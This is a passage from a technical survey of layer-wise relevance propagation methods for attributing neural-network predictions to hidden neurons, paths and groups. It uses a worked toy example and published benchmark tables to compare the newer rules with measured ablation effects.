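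With 1,000 classes, an even spread gives the most plausible rival hardly any weight. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida's softmax-gradient LRP (2019) instead starts from the derivative of the softmax probability $p_t$ with respect to each logit:

$$R_t=p_t(1-p_t),\qquad R_c=-p_tp_c\quad(c\neq t)$$

Suppose a network assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "cat", 0.3 to "dog" and 0.1 to everything else. An explanation of "cat" then starts with 0.24 on "cat", −0.18 on "dog" and −0.06 on the rest. Most of the subtraction falls on "dog", the most likely alternative.

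Both versions start from a total of zero, which in the example gives scores with the correct signs for the wrong reason. With the two outputs 4 and 2 as the only classes, contrastive LRP starts with 4 and −4. Applying z+ below the outputs gives B1 a score of 1 and B2 a score of 3 − 4 = −1, so A1, A2 and A3 score 1, −0.67 and −0.33. These scores should be compared with the effect of ablation on the difference between the outputs, which is 2 for A1, −40 for A2 and −18 for A3. All three signs are now correct. But A2 and A3 affect the difference through B1, while their negative scores come through B2, which adds the same amount to both outputs and so has no effect on the difference.

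Starting with the actual logits, 4 and −2, and using LRP-0 at the top gives B1 a score of 2 and B2 a score of 0, both exactly right. A contrast can therefore help considerably in the layer just below the output. Further down, the scores again depend on the rule. The z+ rule gives A1, A2 and A3 scores of 2, 0 and 0, while LRP-0 gives them 60, −40 and −18.

The 2020 paper on attribution-guided factorization uses a different starting point. It raises the score of the class being explained and scores the other classes by how close they are to it, so that the predicted class doesn't dominate when a user asks about a different one.

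Nam and Lee (2022), in *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation*, combine a class-specific start with the idea of influence. Their method also goes by the name Attribution Equilibrium. They object that under conservation a larger logit only scales the scores, while a negative one reverses all the signs. Their procedure is:

1. Multiply each activation in a late layer by the average gradient of its channel. Positive scores then mark evidence for the class.
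2. Rescale the positive and negative scores to equal totals, then multiply the positive ones by a number $\gamma$ between 1 and 2 that the user chooses. (This $\gamma$ has nothing to do with the gamma rule.)
3. Pass both parts down in proportion to activation times the absolute size of the weight. Give active neurons a further positive share that ignores how active they are, and give inactive neurons a negative share.
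4. Subtract a constant from every active neuron and repeat from step 2 in the next layer.

The total in each layer is $(\gamma-2)\tau$, where $\tau$ is the absolute sum of the starting map, so it depends on the user's choice and not on the output. Step 3 is mainly a split in proportion to absolute size, which Bach and colleagues called unrealistic when applied to a whole classifier. The negative share for inactive neurons is harder to defend as a neuron score, because these neurons are already at zero and zero-ablating them has no effect.

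Nam and Lee used the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the right object. The table shows the share of hits on photographs from Pascal VOC 2007, for all labelled classes and for a subset of difficult images. Excitation backprop is the same rule as z+, according to *Playing the network backward*. Grad-CAM is a heatmap method that stops at a late layer and uses nearly the same map as step 1.

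| Method | VGG-16, all | VGG-16, difficult | ResNet-50, all | ResNet-50, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitation backprop | 0.735 | 0.520 | 0.785 | 0.623 |
| The same with a contrast | 0.766 | 0.634 | 0.857 | 0.741 |
| Contrastive LRP | 0.719 | 0.521 | 0.852 | 0.779 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.866 | 0.740 | 0.903 | 0.823 |
| Gradient hedging | 0.878 | 0.758 | 0.897 | 0.797 |

The top two rows differ only in the contrast, which helps most on difficult images. Gradient hedging does little better than Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and slightly worse on ResNet-50, so its accuracy in this test probably comes mostly from the starting map, before any relevance reaches the lower layers. When Nam and Lee removed parts of the rule, they found that the constant subtraction mattered more than the extra shares for active and inactive neurons. With the subtraction already in place, adding those shares gave no gain over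 the full set of images and at most 1.6 points on the difficult ones.

They left LRP and Relative Attributing Propagation out of the comparison because neither distinguishes classes well. Nam had proposed Relative Attributing Propagation with Lee and other co-authors.

### Dropping the division

Nyiri and Gibaru blame the small denominators in LRP-0, as their demonstration on digits was meant to show, and propose a rule without them. In Relative LRP, the message from upper neuron $k$ to lower neuron $j$ in a fully connected layer is

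$$R_{j\leftarrow k}=\frac{a_jw_{jk}}{M_k}R_k$$

where $M_k$ is the number of neurons that feed $k$. The LRP-0 message has the pre-activation $z_k$ in place of $M_k$. For the same $R_k$ and no bias, a Relative LRP message is therefore the LRP-0 message multiplied by $z_k/M_k$, the average contribution to $k$. Neurons whose inputs nearly cancel pass on very little.

The rule also applies to the output neuron, which has two inputs. B1 gets 1/2 × 4 = 2 and B2 gets 3/2 × 4 = 6. B1's average input is 0.1/3, so it passes on only a thirtieth of its relevance, while B2's average input is 1, so it passes on everything:

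| | from B1 | from B2 | relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A2 | −1.33 | 4 | 2.67 |
| A3 | −0.6 | 2 | 1.4 |
| sum | 0.07 | 6 | 6.07 |

The rule stops the scores from exploding. It also removes a jump in the scores, because B1's messages shrink smoothly to zero as B1 switches off. But A2 now has the highest positive score, even though its ablation effect is −18. The rule gives little weight to A2's inhibition of B1 because B1 is weakly active, which is largely a result of that inhibition.

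This weighting compounds with depth. A walk's relevance is its LRP-0 relevance multiplied by the average contribution at every neuron above the starting point. If the average contributions along one walk are half those along another at each of ten layers, the first walk gets about a thousandth of the second's weight. This may be why the method's heatmaps look so concentrated.

Nyiri and Gibaru say that Relative LRP satisfies conservation up to a factor. The scores of A1, A2 and A3 add up to 1.52 times the output. If we double all three activations, the output doubles to 8, but the scores grow eightfold, so they add up to 6.07 times the output. Because the factor can differ for every input, any nonzero total satisfies the claim. The factor doesn't affect the ranking of pixels within one image, but it matters when someone averages neuron scores over several images, as in pruning, because inputs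 that produce large activations will dominate the average.

The paper also claims that Relative LRP needs no hyperparameters. Its formula has no number to tune, but the scale that training happens to give a neuron's weights plays a similar role. Suppose we multiply B1's incoming weights by 10 and reduce its outgoing weight from 10 to 1. The network computes the same output for every input, and the LRP-0 scores stay at 30, −18 and −8. The Relative LRP scores change from 2, 2.67 and 1.4 to 20, −9.33 and −4, so A2 and A3 switch from positive to negative.

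Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) describe the same kind of dependence in a newer rule of theirs in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*. Rescaling one hidden neuron by a factor of 9, without changing the network's function, raised that neuron's share of an output of 5 from 3.33 to 4.29.

The tests of Relative LRP were again on pixels. Nyiri and Gibaru kept a percentage of the most relevant pixels, blacked out the rest and measured how often the network still gave the right answer.

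- On MNIST digits with grey backgrounds, a small convolutional network reached more than 98% accuracy with the 5% of pixels that had the largest scores in absolute value. The other rules also passed 95% quickly, so this task separates them poorly.
- On photographs of cats and dogs, a classifier built on VGG16 reached 81% with 15% of the input values. The best other LRP rule reached 62%.
- On 2,000 images from 1,000 classes, Relative LRP did better than the other LRP rules on VGG16 and VGG19. With a quarter of the pixels kept, the epsilon rule gave an accuracy of only about 2.5%.
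- On ResNet50, the epsilon rule overflowed unless its constant was larger than 1, and the gamma rule gave very poor images. Relative LRP beat the alpha-beta rule, the only one left to compare it with.

These are clear gains for choosing pixels, at least over single rules with fixed settings. Composites would have been a harder comparison, since Kohlbrenner and colleagues had found that they often beat such rules. The ranking in the 1,000-class tests also ignored signs, so it could not have revealed an error like A2's.

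### Letting each neuron set its own weights

In the 2026 paper, Gibaru and Nyiri return to exact conservation. They treat each rule as the solution to an optimisation problem. Of all the ways to send relevance backward that conserve it at every hidden neuron, the rule is the one closest to a chosen reference. A reference containing all the contributions, with their signs, gives LRP-0, and one containing only the positive contributions gives z+. The theory doesn't determine which reference is right, and they say it doesn't guarantee faithful scores.

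One of their rules conserves relevance at neurons with no negative inputs, such as B2, where the alpha-beta rule does not. It applies alpha and beta only at neurons with both positive and negative inputs, and divides the relevance normally at all others.

Another version sets the weights by activity. The fraction of a neuron's relevance that goes to its positive contributors is its activation divided by the largest activation in its layer. The rest goes to its negative contributors, also with a positive sign. B1's activation is a thirtieth of B2's, so B1 sends 97% of its relevance to the neurons that inhibited it. A1 gets 0.03, and A2 gets 2.67.

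A third rule, Sinkhorn relevance propagation, compares whole flows with the reference rather than how each neuron divides its share. LRP divides a neuron's relevance using only the contributions to that neuron, whereas this method balances the contributions in all layers by repeated rescaling. The Sinkhorn method took 22 seconds per image, compared with 0.16 seconds for z+.

Gibaru and Nyiri compared the rules on VGG-16 with photographs. Like Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, they measured faithfulness by the area between two perturbation curves (higher is better), but they perturbed the image by blurring square patches. They also measured how much relevance fell on an animal, and the correlation between each rule's pixel rankings for the predicted class and the runner-up, which is 1 when the two rankings are the same.

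| Rule | Faithfulness | Relevance on the animal | Correlation between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.053 | 0.736 | 0.76 |
| z+ | 0.431 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| Alpha-beta with repaired conservation | 0.431 | 0.855 | 1.00 |
| Weights set by activity | 0.419 | 0.785 | 1.00 |
| Sinkhorn | 0.329 | 0.642 | 1.00 |
| Random | −0.001 | 0.577 | none |

None of the new rules in the table is more faithful than z+, and all of them stop distinguishing between classes when used throughout the network. But they avoid much of the noise in LRP-0. A barely noticeable change to the input altered the LRP-0 heatmap by 1.5% and the others by about 0.1% or less. The activity weights did best on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer image classifier whose hidden values can be negative. The comparison does not include Relative LRP.

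The same paper traces relevance from parts of an image to hidden channels. In 200 photographs of cats and dogs, a pixel on the animal's head received on average about 2.5 times as much relevance as one on its body, and the relevance for the two regions mostly passed through different channels. These results show how relevance flows under particular rules, but they don't measure how the channels affect the output.

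### Splitting relevance at skip connections

In a ResNet, skip connections (also called shortcut connections) add a block's input to its output. A backward rule has to divide relevance between the connection and the block, because passing the full amount to both would double the total at every block.

Nyiri and Gibaru rescale each branch so that its total relevance at the bottom equals its total at the top, because they saw artefacts in the heatmaps when the branches had different magnitudes. Where the block's input and output have the same dimensions, the skip connection carries the relevance of the block's output down unchanged, and the other branch is scaled to the same total. Both branches then count equally, regardless of how much each added to the sum. The rescaling also reintroduces division by a sum that may be small, which they acknowledge as an exception.

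Otsuki and colleagues proposed relevance splitting in 2024 to keep the total constant instead. They divide the relevance where the branches meet, either equally or in proportion to the branches' absolute values. Suppose the skip connection carries 3 and the block adds −2, so the sum and its relevance are both 1. An equal split gives each branch 0.5, and a proportional split gives the skip connection 0.6 and the block 0.4. LRP-0 gives them 3 and −2. If the layers above respond linearly, those are the true ablation effects, and the other two splits compute the scores of all neurons inside the block from the wrong total. Otsuki and colleagues evaluated their method by inserting and deleting pixels, which cannot detect this kind of error if it cancels out closer to the input.

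### The backward pass as a game

*Playing the network backward* describes relevance propagation as a game between two players who move from the output toward the input. At each neuron, the current player either stops or continues to a neuron below. If the connection to that neuron has a negative weight, the turn passes to the opponent. Counting how often each player reaches a neuron, with each path suitably weighted, gives one total per player. In a ReLU network, the difference between these totals, multiplied by the output, is exactly the neuron's alpha-beta score.

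Changing the game's settings modifies the rule in a controlled way. The players choose a lower neuron with probability proportional to its contribution raised to the power $1/\tau$, so lowering the temperature $\tau$ makes them favor large contributions more strongly. At $\tau=1$ this is the ordinary rule. At $\tau=0.4$, B2 sends 2.55 of its 3 units to A2 and 0.45 to A3, instead of 2 and 1. If only positive contributions count, the scores in the example become 1, 2.55 and 0.45. Another setting makes the players avoid neurons whose values would vary a lot if noise were added to the input.

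The researchers searched 2,021 configurations of their own and competing methods, then tested the selected ones on 565 photographs. The table shows results for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Localisation is the share of relevance that falls on the object. The pixel-flipping score measures how much of the prediction remains when the most relevant pixels are removed, so lower is better. Sensitivity is how much the heatmap changes under small disturbances.

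| Method | Localisation | Pixel flipping, first 20% | Maximum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta rule, $\tau=1$ | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Game tuned for localisation | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |
| Gamma rule | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |

The tuned game finds the object best, but it is the least faithful and least stable of the four. Tuning it for faithfulness instead improved its pixel-flipping score to 6.78, still behind the gamma rule and AttnLRP. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the game again led in localisation, while LRP rules led in pixel flipping. A good score on any test of how well a heatmap covers an object therefore doesn't guarantee that the heatmap is faithful to the model.

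One of the experiments does look inside the network, by measuring how much the players' routes change when the weights are randomised layer by layer. The routes changed almost as much as they differ between two entirely random networks, even though the heatmaps kept some of their structure. A large change is expected because the weights determine the routes, so it doesn't show that a neuron with many routes through it matters to the output.

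### The evidence for single neurons

The table shows the scores that the new rules give in the example and their squared error against the ablation effects. Relative LRP's scores are only meant to be relative, but no positive rescaling would bring their error below that of giving every neuron a score of zero.

| Rule | A1 | A2 | A3 | Error, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect | 1 | −18 | −8 | 0 |
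| Relative Attributing Propagation | 0.84 | 2.18 | 0.99 | 488 |
| Relative LRP | 2 | 2.67 | 1.4 | 516 |
| Alpha-beta with repaired conservation | 2 | 1.31 | 0.69 | 449 |
| Weights set by activity | 0.03 | 2.67 | 1.3 | 515 |
| Sinkhorn | 1.46 | 1.69 | 0.85 | 466 |
| Game, $\tau=0.4$, positive contributions only | 1 | 2.55 | 0.45 | 494 |
| Zero for every neuron | 0 | 0 | 0 | 389 |

Every new rule in the table has a smaller error than LRP-0's 841, but every one gives A2 and A3 the wrong sign. A rule can therefore remove the inflated score without describing more accurately what each neuron does. This example has only three neurons, so it doesn't establish how the rules perform in a large network.

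The published results for Relative Attributing Propagation, gradient hedging, Relative LRP and the tuned game support using them to locate objects or select pixels, but the tests don't compare a hidden neuron's score with the effect of changing that neuron. The best evidence about hidden units still comes from the pruning experiments of Yeom, Hatefi and their colleagues, who used standard rules and mostly removed whole filters.

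Some of the newer ideas would be worth including in such a test. Relative Attributing Propagation correctly ranks the three neurons by the size of their effect, which is what pruning needs, but the test would also have to include z+ and the plain absolute-size split because they are simpler. A contrast between logits is promising for neurons near the output that separate two classes. For finding inhibitors, none of the rules in the table improves on LRP-0, which at least gave A2 and A3 their correct scores.

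## Does tracing paths or groups of neurons give a more exact account?

The rules compared so far give each neuron one score. Other researchers have used existing rules to score paths through the network, the part of a neuron's relevance that passes through a chosen channel, or whole groups of neurons. This can separate effects that a single score adds together. For example, A2's LRP-0 score of −18 combines −20 through B1 with 2 through B2, and the two numbers show that A2 inhibits one neuron and supports the other. But the parts come from the same rule as their sum, so they can contain the same errors.

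### Selecting important paths

Bhati, Neha and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Interpretability With Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, argue that the weakness of existing LRP methods is that they score individual neurons imprecisely. They try to fix this by finding the most important paths through VGG-16. They run LRP, draw the network as a graph, mark its "longest paths" in red and make heatmaps from a few of them (five in their examples). They don't define "longest", but it presumably means carrying the most relevance, since every path from the input of VGG-16 to its output crosses the same number of layers.

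An algorithm selects the neurons for these paths:

1. Subtract the result of the backward pass from the result of the forward pass.
2. Add up the differences along one dimension.
3. Compute the mean and standard deviation of these sums, and set a threshold one standard deviation below the mean.
4. Keep the sums on one side of the threshold and replace the others with zero.

The pseudocode and the written explanation appear to conflict over whether to keep the neurons above or below the threshold. Take four neurons with sums of 5, 1, 0 and −4. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 3.2, so the threshold, one standard deviation below the mean, is −2.7. According to the explanation, the algorithm keeps the first three neurons, whose sums are above the threshold. The pseudocode replaces those sums with zero, so only −4 remains. If a layer's sums followed a normal distribution, the method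 in the explanation would keep about 84% of the neurons, and the pseudocode would keep the other 16%.

The subtraction is a problem in either version. Bhati and colleagues describe the difference as a measure of how much each neuron contributes to the prediction. If the forward result is a neuron's activation and the backward result is its relevance, the differences for A1, A2 and A3 are 1 − 30 = −29, 2 + 18 = 20 and 1 + 8 = 9. The threshold is −21, so the pseudocode selects A1 and the explanation selects A2 and A3. A high relevance lowers the difference, but for the explanation to work, it would have to raise it. The selection also depends on the scale of the output. Dividing the output by 100 leaves the neurons' relative importance unchanged, but the differences become 0.7, 2.18 and 1.08. None falls below the new threshold, so the pseudocode selects no neurons.

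Much of the rest is standard LRP. For the lower layers, Bhati and colleagues give a formula they call the gamma rule, but it contains no $\gamma$ and keeps only positive contributions, so it is the z+ rule. To visualize a selected neuron, they set all the others in its layer to zero and run the pooling and convolution steps in reverse to produce an image. The image can suggest what the neuron responds to, but it doesn't measure the neuron's effect on the output.

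Bhati and colleagues define two error measures, mean squared error and SMAPE (the average difference between predicted and actual values as a percentage of their size). They say they use averaged squared errors to choose the threshold, but they report no values for either measure. Their evidence is a set of pictures for a castle, a barn and a zebra, and a story in which a researcher named John finds that the castle's towers, walls and windows matter. They don't ablate the selected neurons or compare them with the neurons that plain LRP ranks highest. The selection may make a picture easier to read, but it doesn't change any neuron's relevance score.

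### Following relevance through chosen channels

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, offer a more clearly defined way to split relevance. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) runs an ordinary backward pass down to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of every channel to zero except the ones of interest, and then continues to the input. With $z_{ij}$ for the contribution of lower neuron $i$ to upper neuron $j$ and $z_j$ for the sum of these contributions, the message becomes

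$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,m_j\,R_j$$

where $m_j$ is 1 for neurons in a chosen channel and 0 for the others.

If B1 and B2 in the example are channels, choosing B1 gives A1, A2 and A3 scores of 30, −20 and −9, and choosing B2 gives them 0, 2 and 1, which together add up to the ordinary scores. Choosing several channels in one layer adds their scores, while choosing channels in different layers keeps only the relevance that passes through a chosen channel in each of those layers.

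For a photograph of a bird called a northern flicker, an ordinary heatmap mostly marked the head. CRP produced a separate heatmap for each channel involved, and Achtibat and colleagues gave the channels labels such as "dots", "red spot" and "black eyes". The dotted texture of the plumage had the most relevance. They chose the labels by looking at the images in which each channel received the most relevance. The usual practice is to look at the images that activate a channel most strongly, but a strongly active channel may have little to do with the decision.

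In another version of VGG-16, four channels that responded to buttons or keys had similar activations on the same pictures, but their relevance differed. For a remote control, the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth channel had little or no relevance for either class but was highly relevant for typewriter keyboards. Merging the four channels based on their similar activations would therefore have removed a distinction that the network seems to use.

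CRP shows where in the image a channel's relevance comes from but doesn't change how much relevance the channel has. Because of conservation, the pixel scores in a channel's heatmap add up to the channel's relevance. The heatmap can still contain large positive and negative shares, as it does for B1.

Achtibat and colleagues also intervened on hidden channels. In an image of a safe with a watermark, they identified the 20 channels with the most relevance in the watermarked area. They set these channels to zero one after another and recorded the network's confidence in four classes. The channels helped the network recognise the safe, but they weren't decisive. This is a useful check on the channels as a group, but it doesn't compare any individual score with a measured effect. Zeroing a channel also turns it off across the whole image, although it was selected only for its relevance in the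 watermarked area. One of the channels also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, which is a reason for caution in pruning.

In a user study with 25 participants per method, people judged from an explanation whether a black border around an image had influenced the prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
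| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Participants did best with the CRP explanations, although they found them the least clear of the five methods tested. Those who saw integrated gradients did little better than guessing but were the most confident. The study is good evidence that splitting relevance by channel helps people understand a model. It doesn't test whether the channels' scores are accurate, since a person can notice that a channel responds to borders even if its score is several times too large.

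### Walks and the relevance of sets

CRP defines its scores by a procedure. Another approach defines a quantity for every possible route through the network and derives the procedure from it. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (2020) introduced this idea for graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules by passing information between connected nodes. Its method scores walks from node to node by nesting one LRP step inside another.

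In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues extend the idea to arbitrary sets of neurons in any network. Their definition requires that the empty set of walks has zero relevance, that all walks together have a relevance of 1, and that the relevances of sets with no walks in common add up. These are the rules of probability, except that relevance can be negative.

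Dividing the messages in the example by the output of 4 gives the relevance of each walk:

| | through B1 | through B2 | sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| A2 | −5 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| A3 | −2.25 | 0.25 | −2 |
| sum | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

Three kinds of score follow from the table, all with names from probability theory:

- **Joint relevance** is the total for all walks that pass through the chosen neurons in each chosen layer. The joint relevance of A2 and B1 is −5. If the chosen sets are {A1, A2} and {B1}, it is 7.5 − 5 = 2.5.
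- **Marginal relevance** is the total for all walks through one neuron, such as −4.5 for A2. This is the ordinary LRP score divided by the output.
- **Conditional relevance** is a joint relevance divided by the marginal relevance of the neuron one starts from. For A2 given B1, it is −5/0.25 = −20.

Xiong and colleagues describe conditional relevance as the proportion of a neuron's flow that also passes through another neuron. This description can mislead when some relevances are negative, because the values can then fall below 0 or above 1. For example, the conditional relevance of B1 given A2 is −5/−4.5 = 1.11, and that of B2 given A2 is −0.11, which would mean that 111% of A2's flow goes through B1. They also say that adding a neuron from another layer lowers the joint relevance, as adding a variable lowers a joint probability. This is true under the z+ rule, which has no negative shares,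 but not under LRP-0, where B1 alone has a relevance of 0.25 and B1 and A1 together have 7.5.

The propagation rule supplies the numbers. For layers 0 to $L$, a walk's relevance is

$$R(n^{(0)},\ldots,n^{(L)})=R(n^{(L)})\prod_{l=1}^{L}R(n^{(l-1)}\mid n^{(l)})$$

where $n^{(l)}$ is the walk's neuron in layer $l$. Each factor is the fraction that an upper neuron passes to a lower one, and the fractions leaving each upper neuron must add up to 1. The framework therefore doesn't decide between LRP-0, the gamma rule and z+. It gives a consistent way to add up whatever the chosen rule produces.

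### Computing and searching walks

The number of walks multiplies with every layer. Even a small digit classifier with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons has about 25.7 million walks to each output. Xiong and colleagues avoid listing them by using message passing, a standard technique for calculating probabilities. Each neuron holds one number, the total relevance of all permitted walks that reach it from the output:

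$$\mu^{(l-1)}_{i}=\sum_{j\in S^{(l)}}R(i\mid j)\,\mu^{(l)}_{j}$$

Here $S^{(l)}$ is the set of neurons chosen in layer $l$, or the whole layer if none were chosen. To find the joint relevance of A2 and B1, the calculation starts with 1 at the output and gives 0.25 to B1 and 0.75 to B2. It then drops B2 and passes −20 times B1's relevance to A2, so their joint relevance is −5. For the digit classifier, one such pass uses about 234,000 connections instead of 25.7 million walks.

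CRP uses the same masking. Xiong and colleagues show that several existing procedures compute joint relevances. Standard LRP computes the joint relevance of an input and an output. A hidden channel's CRP heatmap gives the joint relevance of an input, that channel and an output. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* computes the joint relevance of a set of nodes that the walk never leaves.

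Finding the most relevant walk is harder than scoring a given one. One approach is to find the most relevant channel in a high layer, then the most relevant channel feeding it, and so on. Xiong and colleagues point out that this often misses the combination with the highest joint relevance. In the example, B2 has more relevance than B1, so the search goes to B2 and then to A2, a walk with a relevance of 2 before normalisation. It misses the walk through A1 and B1, which has a relevance of 30. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2023) solves this problem by keeping track of the strongest walks during message passing, instead of summing over walks as the earlier method does. One of its algorithms finds the most relevant neuron-level walks exactly, in polynomial time, for any feed-forward network. A second, approximate algorithm searches for walks between blocks of neurons.

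Even an exact search for the most relevant walk depends on the accuracy of the relevance scores. In the example, the walk through A1 and B1 has the highest relevance, 30, but that score comes from an initial slope that holds only for a very small decrease in A1.

### Comparing scores from different layers

Xiong and colleagues normalise relevance so that it adds up to 1 in every layer, which they say makes scores from different layers comparable. They demonstrate this on a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a hidden state forward. The sequences had 100 steps, and only the input at step 80 determined the correct answer. Step 80 had the highest score when relevance was normalised, but without normalisation the relevance became extremely large in the early steps.

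This test used an alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=1.5$ and $\beta=0$. Because $\alpha-\beta$ isn't 1, the standard version of that rule multiplies the total relevance by 1.5 at each step, or by about 58 over ten steps. The experiment therefore shows why conservation matters, but not that the framework improves on a conserving rule such as z+.

A common total also doesn't mean that equal scores have equal effects. Deleting either A1 or B1 lowers the output by 1, but A1 has thirty times as much relevance as B1. A single ranking of neurons from both layers would still put A1 far above B1.

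Normalisation can inflate scores when neurons have biases. The framework allows users to leave biases out of the propagation, in which case all of a neuron's relevance goes to its inputs. This raised A1's score to 300 when B1 had a bias of 0.9. Treating the bias as an extra input could avoid the inflation. The framework already handles inputs that enter at a higher layer by copying them down to the bottom of the network through connections that leave them unchanged. It handles skip connections similarly, by adding a copy of the skipped value in each layer in between.

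The framework also has an alternative that splits each walk's relevance equally among the neurons on the walk. The resulting scores add up over neurons in different layers, so they can be used, for instance, to divide a prediction among several circuits. In a preliminary comparison on one image, Xiong and colleagues found that these scores depended less on which neurons were chosen than joint relevance did, probably because they include partial credit for walks that are only partly inside the chosen set.

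### Measuring what a pair contributes

To check joint relevance, Xiong and colleagues compare it with the results of removing neurons. For neurons $A$ and $B$ in different layers, the joint contribution is

$$C(A,B)=f-f_{\setminus A}-f_{\setminus B}+f_{\setminus AB}$$

where $f$ is the original output and the other terms are the outputs without $A$, without $B$ and without both. It equals the ablation effect of $A$ while $B$ is present, minus the effect of $A$ once $B$ is gone. For three layers, the formula combines eight outputs in the same way.

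For A2 and B1, the four outputs are 4, 22, 3 and 1, so the joint contribution is 4 − 22 − 3 + 1 = −20. The next table gives all six pairs, with joint relevance multiplied by the output so that it is on the same scale. The last two columns give pair scores from simpler methods.

| Pair | Joint relevance | Joint contribution | Sum of the two LRP-0 scores | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
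| A1, B1 | 30 | 1 | 31 | 1 |
| A2, B1 | −20 | −20 | −17 | 3 |
| A3, B1 | −9 | −9 | −7 | 2 |
| A1, B2 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 4 |
| A2, B2 | 2 | 2 | −15 | −17 |
| A3, B2 | 1 | 1 | −5 | −6 |

Joint relevance exactly matches the measured contribution for five of the six pairs. Looking at walks shows that the whole error in A1's score comes from the pair A1 and B1, where the flow is 30 and the measured contribution is 1, but it does not correct the error.

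A lower neuron's share of an upper neuron's relevance is also a warning sign when it is greater than 1. If the upper neuron is a ReLU with no bias, the lower neuron then contributes more than the whole pre-activation, so removing it switches the upper neuron off. Capping such shares at 1 would give A1, A2 and A3 scores of 1, −18 and −8, which are their ablation effects. The capped scores no longer conserve relevance, and they would be less exact in a deep network, where removing one neuron can change many later ones. The cap would also miss inactive neurons that switch on when a neuron inhibiting them is removed. But it takes so little computation that it is worth testing.

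### How well joint relevance predicts contributions

Xiong and colleagues tested the method on the MNIST digit classifier described above and on VGG-16. They used LRP-0 for the digit classifier. For VGG-16, they used a composite with the flat rule in the first layer, the z+ rule in the other convolutional layers and the epsilon rule elsewhere. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each score and the joint contribution, averaged over the whole MNIST test set for the digit classifier and over 100 random ImageNet photographs for VGG-16.

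| Sets of neurons | Joint relevance | Summed LRP scores | Removing the set | Summed activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pairs | 0.947 | 0.457 | 0.196 | 0.151 |
| MNIST, triples | 0.447 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| VGG-16, pairs of channels | 0.528 | 0.0005 | 0.043 | 0.0005 |
| VGG-16, pairs of clusters | 0.399 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.162 |

Each pair in the digit classifier has one neuron from each hidden layer, and each triple adds an input pixel. A cluster is a group of image positions with similar activations. Xiong and colleagues divided one early layer and one late layer into eight clusters each.

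They also added up the joint contributions of the sets that each method ranked highest. Joint relevance again did better than the other scores.

The other methods in the table weren't designed to measure interactions, so the gaps are less impressive than they look. Xiong and colleagues say they had no existing method to compare with, so they chose intuitive substitutes. The example shows how these can fail. A1's weight to B2 is zero, so the two neurons have no joint contribution, yet their summed LRP scores are the highest of any pair. Across the six pairs, the correlation with the joint contributions is 0.49 for summed scores and 0.73 for joint relevance. Both are calculated from the same LRP-0 messages, which give A1 an inflated share.

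The column for removing both neurons contains measurements rather than approximations, but its correlation with joint contribution is −0.48. It measures the combined effect of the two neurons, including everything each does without the other. A low correlation in the table therefore doesn't mean that a method scores neurons inaccurately, and the 0.947 for joint relevance doesn't mean that LRP-0 scores single neurons accurately.

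A more demanding comparison would use gradients. For neighbouring layers of a ReLU network without biases, the joint relevance under LRP-0 is the product of the lower neuron's activation, the connecting weight and the gradient at the upper neuron. For A1 and B1, this is 1 × 3 × 10 = 30. The gradient formula avoids the inflation that can occur when a rule leaves biases out, so it might match or outperform joint relevance on the MNIST pairs.

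The neurons' position in the last two hidden layers can explain the high correlation for MNIST pairs. If the explained output is a logit, it is a weighted sum of the upper layer's activations, as in the example. Without biases, joint relevance can then be wrong only when removing the lower neuron switches the upper one on or off, which should be uncommon when the upper neuron has 256 inputs. With pixels included, two layers of ReLU neurons can switch, and the correlation drops to 0.447. Squaring the correlations suggests that a straight line would explain roughly 90% of the variation for the MNIST pairs, 20% for the triples, 28% for the VGG-16 channels and 16% for the clusters.

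For clusters, joint relevance does only slightly better than the substitutes. Each cluster covers a whole region of the image in all channels, so the interaction between two clusters may follow their separate effects more closely than it does for two channels. The heatmaps still showed information that the ordinary one didn't. For a photograph of a goldfish, the pairs ranked first and third marked the upper and lower parts of the body, and the second and fourth marked the background.

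Joint contribution also isn't a perfect measure of flow. Suppose two neurons in one layer each have an activation of 1, and a later ReLU neuron adds their activations, subtracts 1 and passes the result, 1, to the output. A lower neuron feeds only the first of the two. No walk passes through both the lower neuron and the second one, so their joint relevance is 0. But removing either of them, or both, lowers the output from 1 to 0, so their joint contribution is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. They interact because both are needed to activate the later neuron, although no relevance flows from one to the other. This can't happen with the MNIST pairs if the output is a logit, but it can in VGG-16, where some of the disagreement may come from using joint contribution as the measure.

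### Scoring a group for deletion

An engineer who wants to delete several neurons at once needs the effect of removing the group. For that purpose, the relevant walks are those that pass through at least one of its members. Adding the members' scores counts a walk twice if it passes through two of them, so the joint relevance has to come off:

$$R(A\text{ or }B)=R(A)+R(B)-R(A,B)$$

Xiong and colleagues connect this quantity to Symbolic XAI, a method that scores logical combinations of features with "and", "or" and "not". In the example, the correction works surprisingly well:

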